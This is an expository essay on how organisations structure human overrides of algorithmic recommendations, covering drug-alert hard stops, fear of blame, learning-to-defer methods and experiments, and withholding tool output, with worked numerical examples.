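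Nasuhara and colleagues checked records for up to 28 months and found no incidents from the overridden combinations. But with only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could still be almost 3%. They could not analyse why doctors had overridden the alerts, because nearly all the doctors had selected "others" as the required reason. Adding a password had not led doctors to give more informative reasons.

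The design confused some doctors who did not know the system. They clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert and discovered that they had cancelled the prescription. Doctors also had to handle the same alert again when a patient came back. With same-day repeats counted once, the 170 cases produced 531 alerts, so each case triggered alerts on an average of about three separate days.

Requiring a second signature for an override adds another person's judgement as well as a delay. At the Allegheny child-welfare hotline, supervisors let call workers decline about a third of the cases with a mandatory flag, so approval was evidently not hard to get. The requirement may even encourage overriding, because a worker whose supervisor has agreed is less likely to take the blame alone for a bad outcome.

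### A hard stop in a randomised trial

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues published in 2010. It tested a hard stop on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin. Nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals took part. Half would see the new alert if they tried to prescribe the two drugs together. The other half would get a warning call from a pharmacist, which was already the hospital's practice.

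According to the alert, the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Doctors could get around the alert by phoning the pharmacy or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the on-screen option for only seven alerts.

The hard stop cut the share of orders that doctors repeated by about half. Doctors reordered the drug within ten minutes after 43% of the 194 alerts, compared with 86.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared. Strom and Schinnar describe the alert group as 88% less likely to reorder, but this figure refers to statistically adjusted odds. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though it had not disappeared when the study ended.

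The university's ethics board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the control group should go without it. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers looked for unintended harm every month. They found four patients in the alert group whose treatment had suffered:

- one waited three days for the antibiotic;
- one, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment;
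- two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

The alerts concerned only 52 patients, and roughly one in 13 of them had a delay or omission that the researchers linked to the hard stop. The medical records did not show that any of these patients had an infection or a blood clot as a result, but the board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early.

The trial counted every abandoned order as a success, so the 57% would include any case in which a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient needed. The trial also cannot show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. Strom and Schinnar point out that this would require examining what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

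Other hard stops have led clinicians to work around the software. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a review of 32 articles, conducted by researchers at Yale. Hard stops did better than milder alerts in three of the four studies that compared them, but none of these studies compared rates of harm to patients. In one hospital, clinicians could not continue with a form for patients' notes until they had recorded the purpose of chemotherapy, and some stopped using the form. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the level that triggered the alert. False entries are worse than an open override because other staff may rely on them later.

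### When the software has no other route

The Harvard practices' system does not let prescribers override its most serious alerts, which warn of drug interactions that could be life-threatening. The prescriber has to discontinue one of the drugs before going on. The hospital has openly decided that nobody should prescribe the combination through the software. An ordinary form can also prevent a choice by leaving out the option, but that is harder to notice.

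Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives an example from the US Social Security Administration. Examiners who make the first decision on a disability claim must use a program called eCAT, which leads them through the five steps required by regulation and then generates the official explanation of the decision. In one update, the agency prevented examiners from "inadvertently" using rule 204.00 to decide a claim, although it did not change the regulation.

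Talbert takes this to show that software can close off a line of reasoning the law allows. But preventing inadvertent use may only have stopped examiners from making a mistake, so the example does not establish that they lost a lawful option. It does show that an agency can use a software update to remove an option for every examiner at once.

Talbert considers another case stronger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people, and at one point it removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. He cites a study estimating that this cut releases by half. Removing an outcome from the tool is a more serious change than restricting how an official may reach it.

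A missing override route is also hard to detect afterwards. In a disability appeal, the judge sees the explanation that eCAT generated. If the examiner had no way to enter an argument, it will not appear there, and the judge cannot tell from the file whether the examiner rejected it or was unable to include it. The agency's override rate would be misleading too, because a form that allows only one answer produces a rate of zero. Talbert argues that an agency should consider public consultation before changing a system if its use is mandatory, it restricts lawful reasoning across many cases, and its output forms the record that courts review.

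### The recommendation as a default

Overriding can be difficult even when the software allows it with one click, because many people treat a recommendation as the normal choice and think they will have to justify departing from it if things go wrong. Some of the North Carolina systems made the recommendation the default by filling in opioid prescriptions in advance with enough tablets for three, five or seven days. That number stayed in place unless the doctor changed it.

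McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, present a mathematical model of a decision-maker who has information that the tool lacks. She wants the same results as her employer, except that she suffers an extra personal loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. A judge might fear public anger after releasing someone against the tool's advice, and a doctor might fear an audit. People may also feel such a loss without any outside penalty, because they tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains when they compare an outcome with a reference point.

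Call this extra loss Δ. Since it applies only to wrong overrides, it increases l, and the break-even threshold becomes

(l + Δ)/(g + l + Δ).

If a caseworker dreads the consequences of wrongly clearing a flagged claim as much as losing €200, she must be more than 87.5% sure (350/400) that the flag is wrong before she will clear the claim. Suppose she is 80% sure. Clearing the claim would gain the office €10 on average (0.8 × €50 − 0.2 × €150). But once she counts the consequences for herself, she expects to be €30 worse off (€10 − 0.2 × €200), so she orders the investigation even though she thinks the flag is probably wrong.

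A penalty for mistaken overrides differs from paperwork because a caseworker who is certain she is right has no reason to fear it, however large it is, whereas enough paperwork deters even her. The penalty matters most in difficult cases, where she cannot rule out being wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the penalty never improves decisions from the employer's point of view. In some settings, the decision-maker would do better with no recommendation.

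One remedy in the model is for the tool to give a recommendation less often when people are afraid to override it. For example, if caseworkers are afraid to clear flagged claims, the tool should flag fewer claims. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this only for small penalties and under further assumptions about the information available to the person and the tool. Their paper is theoretical, so it explains how fear of blame could suppress good overrides but doesn't measure how often this happens.

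### Pressure from employers

An employer can create this kind of penalty without writing it into any rule. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, argue that staff usually remain responsible for their decisions when their employer introduces a tool, but have no say in whether or how they use it. Managers also expect them to decide more cases in less time. An employee may therefore lack both the time to question a recommendation and the knowledge to defend a different decision. Adensamer and colleagues conclude that a person's responsibility should not exceed their power to decide.

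They designed a questionnaire to find such mismatches. The organisation names who is responsible for each problem a tool might cause, and who has the authority to stop the tool, change how staff use it or correct its data. If the same name does not appear in both places, the software flags a mismatch. They had not tested it inside a working organisation because the pandemic prevented the planned case studies.

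A target for following recommendations would put even more direct pressure on staff. If a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and managers allow staff to override only five, even a caseworker who recognises every error must let five of them stand. The target also gives her a reason to save her overrides for the end of the month, so she might let an error stand early in the month that she would correct later.

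Pressure can also drive staff away from a tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites ethnographic studies of police officers in Los Angeles and of judges and prosecutors elsewhere. Both groups worried that managers could use new predictive tools to monitor their work and limit their discretion, so they resisted the tools. An employer who watches overrides closely may therefore find that some employees obey the tool while others quietly avoid it.

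### Overrides in only one direction

Some rules let people depart from a recommendation in only one direction. For example, a police force might let officers raise but not lower the risk level that a tool assigns to a victim of domestic violence. The reason is that wrongly lowering the level could lead to the victim's death, while wrongly raising it wastes some police time.

The break-even formula gives some support to a rule that bars officers from lowering a level. If wrongly lowering a level does 50 times as much harm as rightly lowering it does good, an officer should be more than 98% sure before doing so. Few officers will ever be that sure, so the ban would prevent few justified reductions. But the ban also applies when an officer knows that the violent partner has died.

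A one-way rule also pushes risk levels upwards. Suppose the tool rates 40 people too low and 40 too high, and officers recognise half of the errors in each group. If they can change the level in both directions, they correct 40 errors and the number of people at each level stays about the same. If they can only raise it, they correct 20 errors, 60 remain, and 20 more people qualify for extra protection. A force with a fixed number of patrols has to spread them more thinly, which can leave the people in greatest danger with less protection.

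Fear of blame can push overrides in one direction even where the rules treat both directions alike. A judge may face public anger for a mistaken release, but her mistaken detentions stay hidden because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released (the "selective labels" problem). The penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model therefore falls mainly on her decisions to release.

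### Ignoring the tool

The easiest way to refuse a tool is to ignore it, and Pruss found that judges in Pennsylvania routinely did so. Courts there received instructions in 2020 to consult the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates whether an offender is likely to be convicted again. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials across the state. Some judges did not know that their courts were supposed to use the tool, and one did not know whether its recommendations would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert".

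Judges found the risk assessment tool unhelpful mainly because it gave them little new information, not because they distrusted algorithms. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial features, including the risk scores that judges would have seen. The remaining version only suggested that judges order more information about low-risk and high-risk defendants, usually a probation officer's report. Many judges thought these reports told them little that they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Even judges who liked risk assessment in general had no use for this version.

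Here, following the tool took more effort than overriding it. A report could take 60 days to prepare, and a defendant might spend that time in jail. Judges could ignore the recommendation immediately and without explanation, which may have spared some defendants a longer wait. Probation officers told Pruss they were relieved not to have received a flood of new requests.

But silent refusal leaves no record of what is wrong with a tool. If the judges had formally overridden the recommendations and given reasons, the commission could have learned that the reports were unhelpful. The commission's early data showed, though, that the tool was having no effect. Yet the tool satisfied the law that called for one, and Pruss argues that it gave the false impression that the state was doing something about mass incarceration.

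### How much friction to add

The argument for making overrides laborious is that the effort most burdens people who have not thought about what they are doing. If an order is blocked, a doctor who dismisses alerts without reading them will notice, and a doctor with a good reason for the order can still phone about it. In Hokkaido, doctors cancelled about a third of the orders that triggered an alert, and some of them may not have known about the danger before the alert.

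Making overrides harder helps only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose doctors make 100 one-click overrides a month, 60 right and 40 wrong. Requiring a phone call prevents 30 of the wrong ones, but busy doctors also give up on 15 of the right ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the hospital is better off, because the requirement prevents 30 errors and causes 15. If withholding a needed drug does three times as much harm as prescribing a dangerous combination, the hospital is worse off, because blocking 15 right overrides does as much harm as allowing 45 wrong ones.

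None of the drug-alert studies measures both how many bad overrides friction prevents and how many good ones. Strom and colleagues' trial counted abandoned orders without separating good decisions from bad ones. Slight and colleagues judged whether overrides were appropriate, but did not test what would have happened if overriding had been harder. Hospitals therefore have to guess, in part, how much friction to add.

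Hard stops, which block an order until someone lifts them, are easiest to justify where an override would almost never be right. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* (CPOE is the system through which doctors order drugs by computer), Strom recommends using them "extremely judiciously" and gives as a suitable case an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Warfarin and the antibiotic were a poor choice by this standard, since some patients taking one urgently needed the other. A hard stop also depends on somebody being available to lift it, and a patient can miss a dose if a pharmacist takes an hour to answer at night.

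For most alerts, showing fewer seems better than making each one harder to dismiss. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the types that clinicians nearly always override for good reason, such as many allergy warnings. Nasuhara and colleagues propose that once a doctor overrides an alert, the software should stop repeating it for a while for the same patient and drugs. The doctor would still have to phone the pharmacist the first time, but not at each of the patient's next visits.

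## Deferral of uncertain cases to a person

A decision-maker can override a recommendation only after seeing it, and by then it may have influenced her. Deferral avoids this influence in the cases the tool is likely to get wrong, because it passes them to a person without a recommendation. Whether deferral improves decisions depends on which cases the tool passes on and how well people decide them.

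### Chow's rule

The oldest rule for choosing which cases to defer comes from C. K. Chow, who studied automatic character recognition in the 1950s. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the version later researchers adopted, in which every deferral carries the same penalty c and the tool should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident.

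Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a review by a person costs c. If the tool's most likely answer is right with probability p, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, so passing the case on costs less when 1 − p is greater than c. For example, if an error costs €200 and a review costs €20, then c is 0.1, and the tool should pass on every case in which it is less than 90% confident.

The welfare office needs a slightly different calculation, because its two kinds of error have different costs. Clearing an overpaid claim loses €150, while investigating a correct one wastes €50. Suppose a caseworker can always find the right answer by spending €15 worth of time on a claim. If the claim's score is p, clearing it has an expected loss of €150p and investigating it has an expected loss of €50(1 − p). Deferral is worthwhile when both losses exceed €15, which happens when p is between 0.1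 and 0.7. If a review cost more than €37.50, the office should never defer, because the better of the other two options never has an expected loss above that amount.

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. If 20% of the claims with a score of 0.05 are actually overpaid, the rule still clears them all, at an average loss of €30 per claim, twice the cost of a review.

### Comparing the tool with the person

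Chow's rule applies the same penalty whenever a case is passed to a person. But people make more mistakes on some cases than on others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a tool that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the tool would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the tool should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

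Madras and colleagues call their alternative "learning to defer". The tool learns from past cases where the person does better and where it does better itself. Mozannar and Sontag write the quantity to minimise as

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the information the tool has about a case, y is the correct answer and m is the person's answer;
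- h is the classifier, the part of the tool that produces an answer h(x);
- r is the rejector, the part that chooses who decides, with r(x) = 0 for the tool and r(x) = 1 for the person;
- ℓ is the cost of the tool's answer, and ℓ_exp is the cost of the person's, which can include her time as well as her mistakes;
- 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, so each case incurs only one of the two costs;
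- E is the average over all cases.

If ℓ_exp is the same number c for every case, this becomes the problem that Chow's rule solves.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, when only errors count, the tool should pass a case to a person who is at least as likely to be right, given the input x, as the tool's best answer. If review time also counts, the person's advantage must be large enough to justify that time. A tool that is 70% confident should therefore keep a case if the person would be right only 65% of the time, while a tool that is 95% confident should pass it on if the person would be right 99% of the time and the improvement is worth the time spent.

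Suppose a tool gets 3% of 800 easy cases and 30% of 200 hard ones wrong, for a total of 24 + 60 = 84 errors. If it defers the hard cases to a person who gets 15% of them wrong, the total falls to 24 + 30 = 54. If the person gets 35% of them wrong, the total rises to 24 + 70 = 94.

A person's average accuracy can be a bad guide here. The table compares two caseworkers, Ana and Ben.

| | Error rate on easy cases | Error rate on hard cases | Total errors if they decide all 1,000 | Total errors if they decide only the hard ones |
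|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 15% | 110 | 54 |
| Ben | 1% | 35% | 78 | 94 |

Only Ana should get the hard cases, even though overall she makes more errors than the tool and Ben makes fewer. Ben would prevent more errors by deciding the easy cases and leaving the hard ones to the tool. That would give 8 + 60 = 68 errors, but he would have to review 800 cases.

These totals assume, as Madras and colleagues do, that the tool's answer stands in every case it keeps. In decision support, however, a person also makes the final decision in those cases and may override the tool. If Ana overrides it in 40 of the easy cases and is right in only 10 of them, she corrects 10 errors but introduces 30, which raises the total from 54 to 74.

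The office also has to know the correct answer, y, in enough past cases to compare the tool with its staff. For decisions such as bail, the selective labels problem makes this hard.

### Training with a surrogate loss

An organisation seldom knows in advance how often its staff will be right on each kind of case, so the tool has to learn this from data. Training software usually improves a model through many small changes to its parameters, each of which slightly reduces the loss. This doesn't work with a count of errors, because the count jumps when a score crosses the cut-off and otherwise stays the same. If a small change moves a score from 0.41 to 0.42 and the cut-off is 0.5, the decision stays the same, and the count doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that these jumps make it computationally intractable to minimise the deferral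 loss directly for most families of models.

Researchers therefore train the model on a surrogate loss, a smooth formula that they can minimise in place of the real one. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 among the possible answers, including "defer", and the loss on one case is

−log(share of the correct answer) − 1{m = y} · log(share of "defer").

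The first term falls as the correct answer's share grows. The second term applies only if the person was right, and it falls as the share of "defer" grows. The shares add up to 1, so when the person was right, lowering one term limits how far the other can fall.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's share settles at its probability divided by 1 + a, where a is the person's probability of being right. The share of "defer" settles at a/(1 + a). Suppose the two possible answers in a hard case have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Ana is right 85% of the time, so the shares are 38% and 16% for the two answers and 46% for "defer", and the tool passes the case to her. For Ben, who is right 65% of the time, the shares are 42%, 18% and 39%, so the tool keeps the case. Both choices agree with the error counts in the table.

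A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the best deferral rule. Basic consistency assumes that training can search through every possible model. Mao and colleagues point out that when training is restricted to a family of models, minimising several of the consistent surrogates may not find a model that makes no errors, even if the family includes one. They construct surrogates that are guaranteed to find such a model under stated conditions. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, add that consistent surrogates can still underfit, meaning that the model fails to learn patterns in the data.

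Restricted models are also the reason to train the classifier and the rejector together. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases that a simple classifier cannot handle at once, and a person who is always right about the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

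### When each side has different facts

With deferral, either the tool or the person decides each case, so information that only the other has can go unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. There are four possible answers, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which one is correct. The tool has only one of the facts, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor has only the other, from talking to the patient. Whichever of them decides can narrow the answer down to two possibilities but then has to guess, so no deferral rule can be right more than half the time. If the doctor enters her fact into the tool, the tool can be right every time.

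Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose that the tool should sometimes ask for a person's input, up to a set limit, and then make the prediction itself. In their example, if the doctor has time to answer in 20% of cases, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The example exaggerates the problem, since a doctor can normally look at the vital signs herself. In experiments with synthetic and real expert data, the method did better than deferral when the experts supplied more than a bare answer. However, the person only supplies evidence and the tool decides, which may be unacceptable where the law requires a human decision.

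### Deferral and triage

A tool that moves suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list performs triage, not deferral. Triage means sorting cases by urgency or by how much attention they need. The radiologist still reads every image, so a wrong score usually causes a delay. With deferral, the tool answers some cases and passes the others to a person without an answer. If the tool's answers are final, a wrong one can mean that nobody reads an X-ray that shows disease.

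Mozannar and Sontag describe content moderation in which software filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. As in deferral, the software decides some cases alone. However, it does not select the cases in which a person is likely to do better, so the moderators also receive many posts that are obviously harmless.

Suppose a trial finds that after a hospital introduces a sorting tool, its radiologists read 40% fewer images without missing more disease. The hospital has saved work safely, but the result does not show that radiologists decide the remaining images better than the tool would. To test that, researchers need the tool's hidden answer, the radiologist's answer and a reliable diagnosis for each image the tool passed on.

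### The message that comes with a deferred case

Researchers often test deferral by simulation. They take answers that people gave when working alone and calculate what would have happened if a tool had passed some of the cases to them. This method assumes that people decide a deferred case the same way they would without a tool, but experiments with people contradict this.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) worked with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their tool scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for whether it contains an animal, and defers to a person if the score is within a set interval. They tested many intervals on past data to find the most accurate one within a limit on deferrals, and settled on deferring 1% of photographs. In these data, individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the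 tool 97.2%. A perfect choice between the two for every photograph would have been right 99.4% of the time.

In the experiment, each participant judged 80 photographs that the tool had deferred. Participants saw no message for 20 of them, only a notice that the tool had deferred for another 20, only the tool's prediction for another 20, and both for the rest. They were significantly more accurate when they were told that the tool had deferred but were not shown its prediction.

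Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the tool's predictions were right for half of them, which is no better than chance. Showing predictions for deferred cases may do less harm where more of those predictions are right. But deferral is meant to select cases in which the tool is unreliable, so the result gives good reason to hide the prediction. It also counts against showing a recommendation under a "low confidence" label, and perhaps against offering a button that reveals the hidden prediction.

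*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result from a larger study with professionals. In the study, 259 clinicians in nine US states each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for up to three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They decided the first three cases without a tool. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the tool's predictions, and 134 saw only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

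The results cover the diagnoses that the tool got wrong and a few correct ones that the researchers also hid to make the system more realistic. Without the tool, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time. When they saw its wrong predictions, this fell to 50%. Deferral recovered part of the loss, but clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat a condition significantly more often than clinicians working without a tool. This effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice.

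The clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had to tick a box beforehand confirming that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily. Accuracy alone would not reveal a shift from unnecessary treatments to missed ones. Suppose that out of 100 decisions, clinicians working alone miss 20 needed treatments and give 18 unnecessary ones, while after a deferral they miss 28 and give 10. They are right 62 times either way, but if a missed treatment does twice as much harm as an unnecessary one, the total harm rises from 58 to 66.

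The study used written cases rather than real patients, and the cases without a tool always came first, which could affect the comparison. Its deferral system was also better than any hospital could build, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. A real system would still show some wrong predictions. The two experiments are compatible, since people can become more accurate on deferred cases and still make more of the dangerous errors. In both, the person's accuracy depended on the design of the deferral, so an organisation has to measure that accuracy with the deferral system running.

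### Deferred cases that are mostly alike

A tool tends to be least certain about the kinds of case that were rare in its training data, so it can send a reviewer a disproportionate share of them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the tool deferred 10% of all images, it deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class, depending on the method.

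They then studied how this affects people in an online experiment, where 226 participants each sorted 150 deferred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some saw equal numbers of each, and the others saw 90% of one kind. Participants did worse on whichever kind was more common. They correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Across the 135 smooth galaxies in the second case, that is about 13 more errors than at 72% accuracy.

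This is surprising, because research on airport screening and mammography has found that people tend to miss the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants behaved like students who distrust a test in which the answer is "B" six times in a row. Participants in the uneven groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched after a long run of identical answers. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were members of the public who got no feedback. Trained radiologists who know how common a disease is may react differently.

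Telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven might help, as might building the effect into the deferral rule. Pesenti and colleagues suggest both remedies but did not test either, so the evidence from real people covers only the problem.

### Reviewers who tire, change or run out of time

The formula for learning to defer assumes that a person is as accurate at the end of the day as at the beginning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of cancer-free scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

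Suppose Ana errs on 15% of 100 hard cases in the morning and on 35% of another 100 in the afternoon. If the tool defers all of them, the office makes 24 + 15 + 35 = 74 errors. If the tool decides the afternoon cases itself, erring on 30%, the total is 69. Giving Ana a proper break might do better than either, because the total would be 54 if she returned to her morning accuracy.

Mou and colleagues built a tool that adjusts its deferrals over time, using a learned pattern of how a person's accuracy usually varies and any recent results that someone has checked. They tested it on everyday images, chest X-rays and offensive tweets, with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time. On the everyday images, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than that of a tool that ignored time. Most of the gain came from the learned pattern, and accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points without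 feedback on recent results.

They also replayed the recorded answers of three real people who had labelled the everyday images. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance. Recorded answers cannot show how people would react to a tool that sends them less work when it estimates that they are tired. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between methods visible. They say the method still needs to be validated with real clinicians and moderators, and warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

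A deferral rule fitted to one person will not suit their replacement. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a tool that adapts to a new person after seeing a few of their decisions. The test used only ten simulated experts, each always right about certain classes of image and always wrong about the others. This makes their strengths much easier to learn than those of a real colleague.

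Reviewers have limited time. If Ana can review only 100 of the 200 hard cases, the office makes 24 + 15 + 30 = 69 errors instead of 54. She should get the cases where her advantage over the tool is largest, which are not always the cases where the tool is least certain.

The experts available can also change from day to day. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns as cases arrive and experts come and go. The method's regret is its extra loss compared with the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Under the paper's assumptions, total regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The guaranteed limit on average regret per case therefore shrinks slowly, becoming ten times smaller after 1,000 times as many cases.

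This method learns only from the actions it takes, so it has to try others at random. With an exploration rate of 2%, about 20 of every 1,000 cases would go to a randomly chosen expert or get a randomly chosen answer. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a benefits office could hardly defend it to a claimant. The method is supported by proofs and by experiments on synthetic and real-world datasets, which do not show how a live team of reviewers would perform.

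### Biased reviewers

Deferral can pass cases to someone who treats one group worse than another. Suppose half of the hard cases come from group A and half from group B, and the tool errs on 30% of the cases in each group. The reviewer errs on 10% of the cases from group A and 40% of those from group B. Passing all the hard cases to her lowers the overall error rate from 30% to 25%, but raises the rate for group B from 30% to 40%.

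| Who decides | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool decides all | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| The reviewer decides all | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| The reviewer decides A, the tool decides B | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Learning to defer would lead to the last option if the tool can distinguish the groups, because that option is the most accurate. Group B does no worse than with the tool alone, but the gap between the groups grows from zero to 20 errors. Madras and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unequal error rates, so that training balances accuracy against equal treatment.

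They tested this with three kinds of simulated decision-maker: one who is accurate but ignores fairness, one who is strongly biased, and one who is unreliable for some groups. They report that deferral made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even with biased or inconsistent decision-makers. They used simulations because they had found it difficult to obtain data on real decisions.

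The remedy also depends on unbiased records of the correct answer. If a welfare office treats its caseworkers' past decisions as correct, a caseworker who wrongly rejects group B's claims will appear accurate, and the tool will learn to send her more of those claims. A rule that gives group A a human decision and group B an automated one may also be hard to justify, even if it reduces errors in both groups.

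### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Deferral fails without warning when the tool is wrong but its score suggests near certainty. Bondi and colleagues' tool defers a photograph only if the score is inside the chosen interval. If an animal is hard to see and the score is 0.01, the tool labels the photograph "no animal" and nobody looks at it. Such errors become more likely when new cases differ from the training data, because past accuracy is then a poor guide to how far to trust a score.

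Suppose a change in the law creates a new type of claim. It accounts for 100 of the 800 claims that the tool rates as easy, and the tool gets 40% of those 100 wrong. Errors among the claims it keeps rise from 24 to 61, with 40 from the new type and 21 from the other 700. The tool still defers 200 claims, so neither the deferral rate nor the reviewers' accuracy reveals the problem.

Better reviewers cannot correct these errors, because they never receive the cases. One remedy is to measure how much each case differs from the training data and defer novel cases as well as those with low confidence. Pesenti and colleagues mention novelty among the measures that existing deferral rules use. But a new type of claim may look ordinary in the database if the form has no field for what changed.

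Neither experiment on deferral messages can show how well a novelty check works with people, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and Bondi and colleagues showed participants only photographs that the tool had deferred.

Reviewers can also check a random sample of the cases the tool does not defer, as part of monitoring the tool overall. A sample of 40 claims would include about five of the new type, and the tool would have made errors on about two of them. Five is too few to estimate an error rate, but a caseworker who reads five claims made under a law new to the tool may recognise the problem immediately.

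## Withholding or postponing the tool's output

Deferring low-confidence cases doesn't catch errors made with high confidence scores, but an organisation may know about a weakness that those scores don't show. For example, when the law creates a new type of claim, a welfare office can hide all of the tool's output for that type from the first day.

Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, call such planned restraint "algorithmic resignation". An organisation sets criteria in advance for when its staff should work with less help from a tool, or none. The criteria can concern how well the tool performs, for example on cases unlike its training data. They can also depend on the user's expertise, since a junior doctor may gain more from assistance than a senior one. Other criteria come from law or professional rules. A law firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research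 but not for dealing with clients. EU data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and a decision still counts as solely automated if the person involved cannot influence the result. Bhatt and Sargeant suggest barring access to the output where the law requires more human engagement.

Resignation ranges from disclaimers to a complete bar. A content-moderation tool might display a warning of high uncertainty and suggest a manual review, while a chatbot might refuse to answer a question that borders on legal advice and give general legal information instead. Only measures that hide the output count as withholding, because a warning leaves the recommendation visible.

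Bhatt and Sargeant also propose using deferral software to hide uncertain predictions, so their term covers some deferral. Unlike deferral, withholding doesn't depend on the tool's estimate for each case, so staff know beforehand which cases they will handle alone, and an auditor can check the rule without seeing scores. Withholding also works when the scores are badly calibrated, but it hides the tool's right answers along with its wrong ones.

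Whether withholding the output is worthwhile depends on how well people perform with and without it, not on how well the tool performs alone. Suppose the tool is wrong on 40 of 100 new claims, and caseworkers who see its output correct half of those errors and add none. They make 20 errors. If they would make 15 without the tool, the office should hide the output, but if they would make 25, it should keep showing it. Bhatt and Sargeant's paper is a proposal and contains no experiment that makes this comparison.

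### A refusal written into software

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a diagnostic tool for African clinics that enforces such a rule in its code. Aletheia runs a small language model on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection, and gives clinicians a ranked list of possible diagnoses based on the symptoms they enter. Its developers did not want it to recommend doses, because they consider a wrong dose the most harmful output it could produce. Such a model will ordinarily answer if asked what dose of an antibiotic to give a newborn, and the developers did not trust a written instruction to prevent this.

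Separate software therefore checks the clinician's text before the model starts. It refuses five classes of request:

- doses for children or doses based on body weight;
- doses of controlled or sedative drugs;
- doses of other drugs;
- prescriptions;
- lethal doses.

The software refuses only if it finds both wording that marks a request and wording that marks a hazard. A note reading "gave 500 mg ceftriaxone at 0600" mentions a dose but contains no request, so a simpler rule would raise a false alarm. The check runs before Aletheia searches its store of earlier cases, so a clinician cannot get round it by retrieving an old answer. The same text always gets the same result, even if the developers retrain or replace the model.

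Walusimbi and colleagues tested the check on 21 held-out pieces of text. It refused nine and let 12 through, all correctly. This is good evidence that the rule works on straightforward examples, but nine refusals across five classes averages fewer than two per class. A check that missed one dangerous request in five would still catch all nine about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The results are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 28% and a false-alarm rate of up to about 22%.

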